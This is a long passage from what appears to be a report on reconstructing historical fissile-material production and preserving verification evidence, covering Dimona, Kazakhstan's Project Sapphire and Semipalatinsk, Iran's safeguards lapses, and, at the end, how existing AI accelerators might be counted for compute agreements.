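Tritium production affects the estimates because the lithium used to make it absorbs neutrons, so the reactor needs richer fuel. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin calculate that this lowered K from 1.04 to 0.86 grams per megawatt-day. In their reconstruction, the reactor therefore had to run at 86 megawatts after 1977, up from 71, to keep making 20 kg of plutonium a year. K also depends on the fuel design. For uranium enriched to about 1 percent, the 2011 model gave 0.77 grams per megawatt-day, and the 2021 model gave 1.04 using thicker rods that outsiders know about only from Vanunu.

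Nobody has confirmed where Israel would have obtained enriched fuel. It could have built a small enrichment plant, especially if it reused uranium recovered from the reactor. At such low burnup, that uranium had lost little of its uranium-235. Another alleged source is the plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania, which had the largest commercial shortfall in the American HEU account. About 300 kg of weapon-grade uranium, blended with natural uranium, would have fuelled Dimona for more than two years in the early 1970s.

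The largest uncertainty concerns the years since Vanunu left. If production never slowed, 680 of the 1,070 kg of plutonium were produced in 1987 or later, but Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin had no new information about how the reactor ran in that period. They think Israel may have had enough plutonium by then and kept the reactor going mainly to replace tritium lost to decay. They therefore also calculated the total with plutonium production halved from 1997, which gives 830 kg, and from 1987, which gives 730 kg.

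They admit that the halving is arbitrary, and their own physics supports a smaller cut. Leaving the fuel in the reactor about ten times longer would lower K to 0.68, but at 86 megawatts the reactor would still make about 16 kg a year. If that change came in 1997, the total would be about 970 kg, above their range. Long shutdowns at an ageing reactor could bring the total back down. The "± 100 kg" therefore describes the scenarios they found plausible and has no statistical meaning.

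### Evidence from satellites and the air

The reactor's heat leaves through two cooling towers, so analysts have looked there for signs of higher power. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin compared a US spy satellite image from September 1971 with a commercial satellite image from February 2021 and found no new towers. This is some evidence against a large increase in power, but the operators could have replaced the equipment inside the towers or added another cooling system. The comparison provides little evidence about the increase to 70 megawatts, which may have happened before the 1971 image was taken. The Wisconsin Project reports that Israel persuaded France to build the cooling circuit three times larger than the reactor's nominal size required.

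Steam over the cooling towers in the 2021 picture showed that the reactor was running that day. Thermal infrared images can show this even when no steam is visible, because working towers are warmer than their surroundings. A long series of images could narrow the estimate of downtime. Estimating the reactor's power from the towers' temperature is much harder, because evaporation carries away much of the heat and the reading depends on wind and humidity. Glaser and Miller suggested that old satellite images of the towers might reveal whether Israel had reduced the reactor's power since the 1980s.

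Krypton-85 gives evidence about reprocessing because this radioactive gas forms during fission and stays in the fuel until a plant dissolves it. Schoeppner's *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East* simulated the plume from Dimona for every day of 2010, assuming that the plant separated about 18 kg of plutonium a year. It found that two or three monitoring stations in the most common wind directions would detect the plume almost constantly, despite the much larger releases from La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain. The best place for a station is a few kilometres from the plant, but putting one there would need Israel's permission.

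Even a clear krypton-85 signal could not be converted directly into kilograms of plutonium. Half of the krypton-85 decays in about 11 years, so fuel stored that long before reprocessing would release half as much gas for the same amount of plutonium. A plant could also trap the krypton, though Schoeppner found no system that had worked outside a laboratory. The International Panel on Fissile Materials considers air sampling generally unsuitable for measuring how fast a plant separates plutonium, but useful for verifying that it has shut down. Sampling now also cannot measure Dimona's early production, because only about 5 percent of the krypton-85 released in 1980 still exists, and it has mixed with krypton from every other plant.

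### The site in 2025 and 2026

Satellite images published in February 2021 showed a deep new excavation near the reactor. The Arms Control Association's *New Work Underway at Israeli Nuclear Site* lists several explanations from experts, including a replacement reactor, an accelerator for making tritium, and work to extend the old reactor's life. According to the Arms Control Association, the analyst Jeffrey Lewis said in 2025, after a structure had started going up on the site, that it was "probably a reactor", but he called that judgement circumstantial.

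The question was still open in November 2026, when Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists published a new assessment. Israel National News' *Study* (2026) reports that images from that year showed a circular structure about as wide as the existing reactor, but the researchers had no evidence that it was another reactor. Israeli officials have said they intend to run the existing reactor until 2040. If the new structure is a reactor, analysts will have to estimate its power and downtime too.

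*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) cites an IPFM estimate that Israel had 800 to 1,000 kg of plutonium by early 2025, enough for 160 to 250 warheads. It puts the arsenal at only about 90 warheads because it judges that Israel probably keeps some plutonium in reserve. At 5 kg each, 90 warheads would contain 450 kg, so roughly half of the estimated plutonium is either in storage or was never made. The assessment also explains that analysts base warhead counts partly on estimates of plutonium and HEU production, which makes the counts a poor check on those estimates.

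### Testing a future declaration

If Israel ever declared its production, outside estimates could expose a large understatement. A declaration of 600 kg of plutonium by the start of 2025 would imply that the reactor had averaged only about 38 megawatts over 61 years, assuming 270 days of operation a year and 0.96 grams per megawatt-day. That average contradicts the accounts of both Vanunu and the American officials, so inspectors would have good reason to ask for the power logs and a sample from the reactor vessel. A declaration of 900 kg would imply about 57 megawatts, which is quite plausible. But 980 kg is also plausible, and inspectors could not tell from the estimates whether Israel had withheld the additional 80 kg, enough for 16 warheads at 5 kg each.

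## Material missing from the records: Kazakhstan after 1991

When Kazakhstan became independent in December 1991, its government did not know how much nuclear material it had inherited. Soviet officials had run the weapons complex from Moscow, and the records and the people who understood them were mostly in Russia. Kazakhstan sent the last Soviet warheads back to Russia in 1995 and joined the NPT, but Kelley points out that no international body systematically verified its disarmament. Two large stocks were discovered gradually: about 600 kg of HEU in a factory warehouse, and perhaps 200 kg of plutonium at a nuclear test site.

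### The uranium in the warehouse

The Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, eastern Kazakhstan, supplied almost half the fuel pellets for Soviet-type power reactors. *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022) explains that the plant had also made highly enriched uranium (HEU) fuel for a secret submarine project called Alfa. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the plant's director, Vitaly Mette, said the uranium had been there since the project ended in 1981.

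Accounts differ on when the Kazakh government found out about the uranium. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* gives 1992, when officials were assessing what the Soviet Union had left behind. Kassenova describes an internal check in 1993, before the plant opened to IAEA inspectors. The plant's staff already knew about the uranium, since they had been storing it for over a decade.

American officials heard about it even less formally. Andy Weber, a diplomat at the US embassy, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Secure Weapons-Grade Uranium* that his car mechanic asked if he wanted to buy some uranium. In September 1993 Mette met Weber in the office of a hunting equipment company, but did not tell him the uranium's quantity or enrichment. In December Mette sent a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos."

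In February 1994 Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, agreed to let an American expert check the claim. Weber visited the plant in March with Elwood Gift, an engineer from Oak Ridge, according to the National Security Archive (2014). Russia did not want the uranium back. Kassenova says it is still unclear whether Russian nuclear officials had forgotten about the uranium. According to Kassenova, the Soviet Union had no precise figures for the nuclear material at its plants.

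### What the measurements added

Gift and Weber brought back eight solid samples, which the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge analysed. *Analysis of HEU Samples from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant* (Gift, 1994) reports an average of 89.62 percent uranium-235, confirming the Ulba plant's figure of about 90 percent.

Six of the samples contained beryllium, so to calculate the amount of HEU in each can, the plant needed to know what fraction of the material was uranium as well as its enrichment. For five of the six, the plant's figure for that fraction was within about 7 percent of Y-12's. For the sixth, a powder, the plant had listed 18.3 percent uranium and Y-12 measured 26.25 percent. If the sample was representative of its can, the can held 43 percent more uranium than the plant's list implied.

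The samples also contained uranium-236, so the Soviet enrichment plants had probably used uranium recovered from reactor fuel. Traces of plutonium seemed to come from at least two sources. Gift thought the metal might have had a different use from the fuel rods. If so, the submarine project would not explain the whole stock.

An American team of 31 arrived in October 1994 to remove the uranium, in an operation called Project Sapphire. The formerly secret *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, released by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes metal chunks, oxide pellets, fuel rods, contaminated graphite and process residues. The material weighed roughly 2,200 kg and filled 1,032 containers. Between 14 October and 11 November the team repacked it into 448 shipping containers, and military cargo planes flew it to the United States on 20 and 21 November. The Y-12 plant later blended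 it down to low-enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards, according to The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire*.

The team removed more HEU than the declared inventory, as Transitions' *The Changing Nuclear Threat* reported in 1995. The published totals can't show how much more, because they don't all measure the same thing. DTRA gives roughly 600 kg of uranium-235. Harrell and Hoffman (2013), in *Plutonium Mountain*, give about 604 kg of HEU, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581 kg. At the enrichment Gift measured, 600 kg of HEU contains about 538 kg of uranium-235. Confusing the two would cause an error of 62 kg, or about two and a half significant quantities.

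Like the surplus at Aldermaston, the extra HEU means the plant's books were wrong. During the repacking, the team found empty canisters with Tehran addresses, according to Transitions. Kelley seems to doubt the rumours that Iran was interested in the uranium, and the empty canisters prove little. But without a reliable figure for how much HEU the plant had received, nobody could rule out an earlier loss.

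### Plutonium at the test site

The Soviet Union conducted 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, also in eastern Kazakhstan. Harrell and Hoffman count 209 of them in 181 tunnels under Degelen Mountain. A full nuclear explosion leaves most of its plutonium mixed with tonnes of rock, where it is very hard to recover. But some devices in the tunnels failed to detonate, and scientists had designed other experiments to produce little or no nuclear explosion.

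In hydronuclear experiments, Soviet scientists used ordinary explosives to crush plutonium or HEU while releasing very little nuclear energy. They fired 85 such devices at Semipalatinsk from 1958 onwards. Other experiments tested how plutonium behaves under shock and may have left whole pieces of metal in shallow boreholes. Scientists also set off small explosions inside kolbas, steel chambers about the size of a railway tank car that trapped the residue.

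When the Russian scientists left, they told Kazakhstan little about any of this. A bilateral agreement required Russia to supply information about the site, but Kazakh scientists complained that they received only "bits and pieces". Meanwhile, people from the impoverished area were digging up copper cable and breaking into the tunnels to steal the rails.

American specialists had already studied the site without learning what was there. For years, satellites had photographed trailers arriving in a remote area, then some kind of test, then crews scraping up the soil and burying it in trenches. Analysts could not tell what the tests were for. In 1993 the United States also began a programme to seal 181 tunnels and 13 shafts so that nobody could use them for nuclear tests again. American staff could go no more than 50 metres into the tunnels, and looking for plutonium was not part of their job.

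### How scientists learned what was there

In early 1995 Kazakh scientists told Danny Stillman, an intelligence specialist at Los Alamos, that they feared there was plutonium in an unguarded part of the site. Stillman had taken part in American hydronuclear experiments and had studied the satellite images for years, so he understood what they told him. He proposed an urgent survey that November, but nothing happened immediately.

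In January 1998 one of those scientists, Kairat Kadyrzhanov, told Siegfried Hecker that a Kazakh survey had detected signs of plutonium and enriched uranium. Hecker, who had just retired as director of Los Alamos, went to see for himself in April. He expected to find a few people using camels to pull up cables, but saw miles of trenches that only powerful excavators could have dug. Hecker (2023) recalls that this sight made him press the three governments to cooperate.

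In July Hecker took his photographs to Arzamas-16, a Russian weapons laboratory whose scientists he had known since 1992. Its director, Radi Ilkaev, said that Russia was finished with Semipalatinsk and feared that Kazakhstan would demand an expensive clean-up. After seeing the photographs, Ilkaev arranged for Hecker to meet two scientists who had worked at the site. At Russia's other weapons laboratory, the designer Boris Litvinov told Hecker about the shock experiments, the failed tests and the kolbas.

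Russian officials took years to release the details. Harrell and Hoffman report several estimates from this period:

| Year | Estimate | What it covered | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1995 | More than 150 kg | Plutonium and possibly HEU in one remote area | Los Alamos staff |
| 1998 | Up to 200 kg | Plutonium in the area Hecker visited | Hecker |
| 2001 | Over 290 kg | Plutonium centred on Degelen | A Kazakh physicist |
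| 2005 | About 100 kg | Recoverable plutonium still inside Degelen | Russian scientists |

The figures cover different areas and dates, so they can't be added, and none comes from a full measurement. The official American estimate was enough material for about a dozen bombs, with a large uncertainty about how much anyone could recover.

### Sealing the plutonium in place

In June 1999 Hecker, Ilkaev and Kadyrzhanov signed an agreement on joint field studies. The United States would pay, Russia would provide scientists and information, and Kazakhstan would do the fieldwork.

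Russia worried that the instruments for detecting plutonium would also reveal its isotopic composition, which was secret. Under a compromise in 2000, American scientists could look at a reading just long enough to confirm that plutonium was present. They then had to erase the reading and bury any samples. The scientists could therefore tell that the crews were working in the right place, but could not verify how much plutonium was there.

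The crews began by building a concrete cover over the boreholes, but the United States suspended its funding in 2001 with the cover unfinished. Scavengers broke into some of the holes. Russian scientists had made a rough inventory before construction started. They compared it with a new survey and concluded that nobody had removed any plutonium.

Crews finished the cover in August 2003, then secured three kolbas in a nearby bunker and three more inside the mountain. Russia supplied the coordinates for one of the kolbas inside the mountain, and Kazakh crews drilled down from the surface and pumped in cement.

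In April 2005 Russian officials told the Americans about the remaining experiments at Degelen. Besides the 100 kg of recoverable plutonium, some of the tunnels contained sensitive weapon components, including high-purity plutonium. In 2006 Russia agreed to take back two of the three most sensitive items and seal the third in concrete. A joint team recovered the dangerous material the following year.

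The work ended in October 2012, after 17 years and about $150 million. Within a year, a Kazakh survey had found five more areas near the mountain with enough plutonium residue to be a proliferation risk.

### What Kazakhstan told the IAEA

Kazakhstan's safeguards agreement took effect in August 1995, nine months after the HEU left Ulba. Its initial report therefore did not need to include that uranium.

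The plutonium at Semipalatinsk was still in the ground. Harrell and Hoffman say that Kazakhstan had to declare all such material on its territory but never formally declared this plutonium. In 1995 the omission could have been innocent. Some Kazakh scientists were already worried, but they had no list of the experiments and no reliable estimate of the amount.

By 2000 that was no longer a good explanation. The three governments had agreed to keep the IAEA out, and their documents called the plutonium "nuclear waste" to maintain the pretence that Kazakhstan did not know about it. Russia feared that an IAEA inventory would reveal the plutonium's isotopic composition. American officials expected delays and leaks. They also said Kazakhstan wanted to avoid embarrassment, though Harrell and Hoffman think it may have gone along because the other two governments insisted.

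Secrecy became harder to justify once crews had filled the tunnels with concrete. Until then, scavengers could have learned from a leak that they were digging beside nuclear material.

Olli Heinonen, the IAEA's head of safeguards, said the three countries had briefed him and that he considered their approach reasonable. Yet when he visited Semipalatinsk in April 2010, American officials helped Kazakhstan keep him away from sensitive areas. Two former IAEA officials said the agency did not suspect Kazakhstan of wanting to use the plutonium and did not think an inventory was worth the cost. Skipping the inventory may have been a sensible use of a limited budget, but Kazakhstan's declaration was still incomplete.

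Safeguards can end once material is "practicably irrecoverable", and American officials hoped the IAEA would decide that this applied to Degelen. Normally the agency would monitor the material first and then approve a plan for disposing of it. Specialists whom Harrell and Hoffman interviewed thought plutonium encased in cement would be very difficult to recover, but Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering wrote in 2008 that recovery would be relatively easy.

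### Why a production balance misses this material

Kazakhstan had made neither the HEU nor the plutonium, so it had no production figures of its own to compare with its stocks. Russia was better placed to draw up a balance, but its balance might not have revealed the missing material either. In a balance like Diakov's, accountants could have recorded the Degelen plutonium as used in tests and the Ulba HEU as naval fuel, and the totals would have matched even though both stocks still existed.

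Plutonium used in an experiment can sometimes be used again. In 1958 American specialists recovered plutonium from two safety tests and built another bomb with it. In 1979 Britain had to collect plutonium left by 1962 experiments at its test site at Maralinga, Australia, though there was too little for a weapon.

The amounts are also too small to show up in an estimate of Soviet production. Two hundred kilograms of plutonium is 25 significant quantities, but less than 0.2 percent of the 125 tonnes that Diakov estimated for Russia's weapons programme.

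### Asking people before searching

Most of the important discoveries in Kazakhstan came from people. At Ulba, the plant's books listed the cans of HEU and gave their enrichment correctly, but Mette told the Americans that the HEU existed. At Semipalatinsk, the Russian scientists' knowledge of the experiments was essential. Kazakh surveys detected plutonium and later found the five extra areas, but Degelen alone covers 116 square miles, and Hecker thought that finding material there without Russian help would be very hard.

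Inspectors should therefore ask for a list of every project that received HEU or plutonium, including cancelled ones, with the amounts issued and returned. For weapons tests, they need to know which devices failed and which experiments left material behind. They could then check the declared figure for material "used in tests" one experiment at a time. They should also interview the people who ran the projects, including any who now live in another country.

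Someone should survey a site before crews seal it. The American programme of the 1990s closed the tunnels without checking for plutonium, and by 2003 scavengers had broken into more than 70 percent of them. The inventory of the boreholes was rough but good enough to determine whether anyone had stolen plutonium.

Harrell and Hoffman doubt that formal treaty negotiations would have achieved the same results, and they are probably right. Russian scientists shared secrets with Americans they had known for years, and might well have refused to tell an international agency. The drawback is that no independent inspector has checked whether Russia's account of the experiments is complete.

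A state also needs to be able to correct its declaration without every late discovery looking like evidence of cheating. South Africa added HEU to its declared stock as staff found and measured more of it. Kazakhstan could similarly have declared the plutonium at Semipalatinsk with its locations and a rough estimate, then added the five new areas when its survey team found them.

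## How evidence is lost over time and what to preserve

Much of the evidence of past production is lost as a side effect of work done for other reasons. For example, the crews who sealed the tunnels at Semipalatinsk in the 1990s only meant to close a test site, but they also made the plutonium inside harder to find. Radioactive decay removes some evidence at a fixed rate, but people usually destroy it sooner, when they clear out an archive, clean a building or reuse old enrichment tails.

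### How long each kind of evidence lasts

The lifetimes below are rough, and those for digital records and human memory are little better than guesses.

| Evidence | How long it could last | What people do that ends it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Paper records | A century or more in a dry store | Routine disposal |
| Digital records | 10 to 30 years without fresh copies | Scrapping the machines and software that read them |
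| Witnesses | Up to about 50 years | Retirement, emigration, silence under secrecy laws |
| Stable isotopes in reactor graphite and metal | Indefinitely | Dismantling, replacing parts, entombing the core |
| Enrichment equipment | Decades | Scrapping machines, fitting new gaskets |
| Tails | Indefinitely | Re-enriching, blending |
| Reprocessing waste | Years for caesium-134, indefinitely for stable barium | Mixing tanks, vitrifying, burying |
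| Americium in plutonium dust | Many decades | Cleaning the glove boxes |
| Krypton-85 in the air | A few decades | Releasing more krypton from other plants |

Radioactive decay hardly affects the evidence in uranium and reactor structures. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so tails from 1950 remain good evidence until someone feeds them back into an enrichment plant.

An object can also survive but become useless as evidence. A graphite block from a dismantled core is of little use if nobody knows where in the core it sat, and North Korea's fuel rods lost their value for the same reason in 1994. Entombing a reactor in concrete does less harm, because the blocks stay in place and a later team could drill for samples, though at considerable cost.

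Vitrifying waste also does little harm to the evidence, unless the plant blends several tanks first. However, *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* notes that waste may remain accessible only until the state permanently disposes of it.

### A dating signal after 36 years

Decay can blur a signal without erasing it. The americium that inspectors used to date North Korea's plutonium dust in 1992 is an example. If A is again the number of americium-241 atoms per remaining plutonium-241 atom, and t is the age in years, then:

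A = 2^(t / 14.3) − 1

This ignores americium's own slow decay, which a laboratory would correct for. Suppose someone had stored dust from three campaigns and measured it again in 2026:

| Year of campaign | A in 1992 | A in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 0.05 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 0.10 | 4.73 |
| 1989 | 0.16 | 5.01 |

In 1992 the value of A for the 1990 campaign was twice the value for the 1991 campaign. By 2026 it is only 6 percent higher. If the laboratory can measure A to within 1 percent, the error in the age of the 1990 dust has grown from about a week in 1992 to about two months in 2026, which is still small enough to tell the campaigns apart.

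Caesium-134 decays much faster, with a half-life of about two years, so only five or six atoms in every million would remain after 36 years. It turns into barium-134, which is stable and so preserves the information, but is harder to measure. Inspectors can detect caesium-134 from outside a container by its gamma rays, but to measure barium-134 they need a sample and a mass spectrometer, and ordinary barium from the plant's chemicals can distort the result.

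### Records and the people who understand them

The model safeguards agreement requires records to be kept for at least five years. That is long enough for routine inspections, which mostly compare one stocktaking with the next, but an operator who did only the minimum could, by the end of 2026, have destroyed everything from before the end of 2021. Inspectors in South Africa could reconstruct production in the 1970s only because engineers there had kept far more than the minimum.

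Britain had a longer retention period but still lost records. In the UNIDIR volume by Podvig and colleagues, Alexander Glaser and Malte Göttsche quote the defence ministry's 2006 account of its HEU, which explains that companies had to keep such records for only 30 years and that some then destroyed them. A log from 1955 could therefore have been destroyed in 1985, two decades before the ministry needed it. The companies have since stopped destroying these records, "but too late for the purposes of this review". Some surviving figures had no units, so a reader could not tell what mass they referred to without help from someone who had worked there.

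Inspectors lose records too. Kelley reports that the IAEA lost its files on day-to-day operations in South Africa sometime in the late 1990s. Staff found some of them in 2008, and the agency shredded them. It had circulated the inspection reports and photographs only to a small internal group, so no other collection existed outside Vienna. All the inspectors who went to South Africa have retired, and many have died.

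This is one participant's account, but Kelley was the team's weapons specialist and had no obvious reason to invent it. The agency's published conclusions survive, but they were summaries for policymakers, and nobody can use them to recheck the inspectors' work or train new inspectors to repeat it.

He describes a similar loss in Washington. In 1995 he tried to interest American agencies in documenting Iraq's former nuclear programme, but they considered it finished and had turned to other matters. By 2002 a new group of analysts was starting almost from scratch, often with intelligence from the 1980s. In Iraq, inspectors had destroyed equipment and then stopped keeping track of the remains, which disappeared. When the inspectors later asked about a building they had blown up, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was.

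### Iran before the strikes

Iran's case shows how both evidence of past activities and control over current stocks can be lost. According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025), the IAEA had been investigating undeclared material and activities in Iran for over two decades, with one pause. The IAEA concluded in its report of 31 May 2025 that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. All three sites had been part of a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

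By then much of the evidence was gone. Iran had demolished the buildings at Lavisan-Shian and removed soil before inspectors visited in 2004. At Turquzabad, workers emptied a warehouse in 2018. Inspectors' swipes the next year picked up particles of processed uranium, but the agency could not tell from them how much uranium had been there, and it never learned where the warehouse's contents had gone.

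Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken assurance, from seals, cameras and inspections, that verified material has not changed. The International Atomic Energy Agency lost it for Iran's centrifuges because Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed monitoring cameras in June 2022. Inspectors no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had built, but they could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there.

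### Iran since June 2025

That ended on 13 June 2025, when Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign that the United States later joined. JNS's *IAEA*, a news story about the agency's findings, puts Iran's stock before the bombing at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, insisted that the safeguards agreement remained in force, and the two sides reached a new arrangement on inspections that September (UN News, 2025). But by November the agency had been able to visit only 13 sites, none of which the strikes had hit, according to The Washington Times (2025), and had lost continuity of knowledge of the enriched uranium.

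The situation got worse in 2026. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* (2026) reported in February that the IAEA could not tell whether Iran had stopped enriching. Another round of military strikes had begun by the time Grossi addressed the Board on 2 March, according to his statement (IAEA, 2026). In June the agency told member states that it could give no information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts" (quoted in All Israel News).

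According to the agency's report of 13 November 2026, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites and had not verified the stock of near-weapon-grade uranium since the June 2025 attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Since June 2026, they had inspected only the Bushehr power reactor, in September.

Inspectors have also never seen Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) explains that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that the agency planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

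Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks, but that it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed. Iran also complained that the agency had not named the attacks as the main cause of the disruption, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

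A country under attack has an understandable reason to hide its uranium, but moving it would leave the same gap in the inspectors' knowledge whether the purpose was to protect the uranium or to make a weapon.

Very little of this loss is physical. Iran's uranium has barely decayed, and if the containers are intact, inspectors could match their numbers and seals to the old lists, weigh them and measure the enrichment. If bombs broke some containers open, Iran could blame the strikes for any shortage. Inspectors might then have to search the rubble for as little as one significant quantity, which is about 42 kg of the 60 percent material, less than a tenth of the stock. Even finding all 440.9 kg would not show what the Isfahan plant had done in the meantime.

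### What to preserve before dismantling a plant

Disarmament can destroy evidence. In *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, Muti, Christopher and Stott (2023) consider a measure more irreversible if undoing it would take more time and resources. By that standard, diluting HEU is more irreversible than storing it under seal, and demolishing a plant is presumably more so than locking it. But inspectors may learn less about the past from diluted uranium or a demolished plant. Muti and colleagues therefore want verification to establish a baseline before anyone removes or destroys weapons, material or facilities.

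No agreed procedure exists, but the cases so far suggest this order:

1. Stop all disposal. Managers suspend shredding, scrapping, re-enrichment and the mixing of waste until staff have listed what exists. This reveals almost nothing.
2. Interview the staff while they can still walk through the plant and explain it. In Iraq, Kelley found the safety department's reports especially useful, because its people provided fire cover for every site in the programme. Witnesses may reveal more than the questions require, so the state may want its own cleared staff to record them first.
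3. Photograph and measure the intact plant, including serial numbers, pipe connections and the position of every future sample. Pictures of a reactor hall may give away little, but pictures of centrifuges could help another country build them.
4. Swipe surfaces and measure the material stuck in equipment before anyone cleans it. The particles can disclose enrichment levels or the composition of plutonium, which some governments keep secret.
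5. Take samples from known positions: graphite or metal from the core, gaskets from several points in a cascade, tails from each layer of a cylinder, and waste from each tank. A few samples disclose little, but a full set could let an analyst calculate total production.
6. Divide each sample and seal the parts in separate stores, with a log of everyone who handles them. This costs little secrecy as long as nobody measures them.
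7. Archive the original logs, with copies at a second site and a list of what the organisation has already destroyed. This is the most sensitive step, because complete logs contain almost everything a state might want to hide.

Dismantling can then begin. If a tank is leaking or a building is unstable, there isn't time for all seven steps, but a crew can usually take photographs and a sample first. Sampling can be quick, as the 2022 exercise at Trawsfynydd showed.

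Kelley would also give someone the sole job of preserving information. He compares this with crime scenes, where one of three investigators observes and documents everything.

Much of the secrecy problem goes away if a state collects evidence now and discloses it later. It could lock up and seal samples without measuring them, while a foreign observer watches and adds a second seal. For digital files, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the contents. The hash reveals nothing useful about the files, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. A matching hash would prove only that the files hadn't changed since the state published it, not that they were accurate to begin with.

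### Collecting evidence without a treaty

In Podvig and colleagues, Glaser and Göttsche propose "cooperative nuclear archaeology", which would let states disclose their production history in stages. A government would first publish its total stocks, which outsiders could compare with their own estimates. It could then break down past production by year, plant or both. Later it would share operating data and open some plants for measurements, adding others as confidence grew. A state unwilling to reveal its total could start with a single plant.

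Glaser and Göttsche want the state and the inspectors to work through the evidence together because the state's own figures will contain honest mistakes. Inspectors who find an inconsistency need someone to explain it, though they should still reach their own conclusions. Sometimes the state will reply that a file no longer exists, so Glaser and Göttsche suggest that it also hand over its rules on keeping and destroying documents to help inspectors judge whether the answer is plausible.

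The first exercises could take place in countries without nuclear weapons. Their civilian plants are often very similar to military ones, their governments can release documents more easily, and nobody would draw conclusions about a weapons stockpile. Allies have already set some small precedents. Americans have sampled British reactors, and Göttsche mentions a joint exercise by the United States and Canada in 2021. As a next step, he suggests that inspectors from states without nuclear weapons examine one or two years of records from a single American or British plant.

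The best argument for preserving evidence now is that destroyed records cannot be recovered, while secret ones can be released later. Kretzschmar warns that many facilities and documents in the nuclear-armed states are already gone or soon will be. Preservation would also help those states manage their own waste and contaminated land. Göttsche cites an American study from 2000 which found that institutional controls on such sites were likely to fail at some point, and whoever is responsible then will need to know what is in the ground.

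Governments have reason to hesitate over a complete archive, because it would be an attractive target for spies. Kelley describes the IAEA's security as primitive, so the agency would be a poor place to keep weapon documents. National storage avoids that problem, but a state that collects its own evidence can leave out whatever incriminates it. Second seals and published codes would make it harder for the state to invent a new history later, because it would have to match evidence it had already committed to, but they would not help with a tank that nobody sampled.

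Even excellent samples would not account for every bomb's worth of material. Göttsche finds new confidence-building measures hard to imagine in the short term, given the war in Ukraine and the mistrust between nuclear powers. That mistrust is a good reason to delay sharing an archive, but a government can still keep one for itself. Because the methods are immature and nobody knows which isotopes or plastics a laboratory will want in 2050, it makes sense to save more material than today's tests require, including spare graphite and undivided pieces of gasket.

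## Establishing how many AI accelerators exist and where they are

Nuclear inspectors often arrive decades after operators have thrown away their logs. Manufacturers' records of AI accelerators, the chips used for large AI models, should still exist because most of the world's stock was made in the past few years. Governments may want those records, since a limit on AI computing that applies only to new chips would leave out every chip already sold. Diplomats have been unable to agree since the 1990s on whether limits on plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU) should cover existing stocks.

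*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds, so one newer chip can count as two or more. Colossus 1, a large training cluster that the company xAI built in Memphis, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If new chips had been banned from January 2026, the existing ones would have been enough for more than 60 clusters of that size.

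### Proposals to declare and inspect existing chips

Under a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), countries would declare their existing chip clusters and could keep using them under continuous on-site verification. The draft suggests combining tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms built into the chips and inspectors, and cites the IAEA's round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared computations to check that the chips had done what their owners said.

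*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that key companies in the supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier. Cameras in data centres would show whether anyone had removed, added or modified chips. These measures would work well for new chips and declared clusters. But a registry opened in 2027 would have no record of a chip made in 2024 unless the maker handed over its old shipment records.

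No government has adopted either plan. The closest legislation is the Chip Security Act, an American bill meant to stop chip smuggling to China. A House committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. One permitted mechanism is a periodic audit or inventory at the chip's approved destination. A later amendment by Huizenga (2026), who introduced the House bill, would begin with an official assessment of which mechanisms might work. In mid-November, Congress was still considering including the Act in its annual defence bill.

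Even if it passes, the Act won't produce a full count of AI chips, because it applies only to those exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It leaves out chips in American data centres, and the quoted text doesn't make clear whether it covers a chip that reached Malaysia in 2024 and has stayed there.

### A production balance for chips

A chip balance starts with silicon wafers, the discs on which a factory makes many processors at once. A packaging plant then joins each working processor to stacks of fast memory. In outline:

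Chips packaged = wafers × processors per wafer × share that work ÷ processors per chip

Chips in service = chips packaged − unsold − awaiting installation − failed or scrapped

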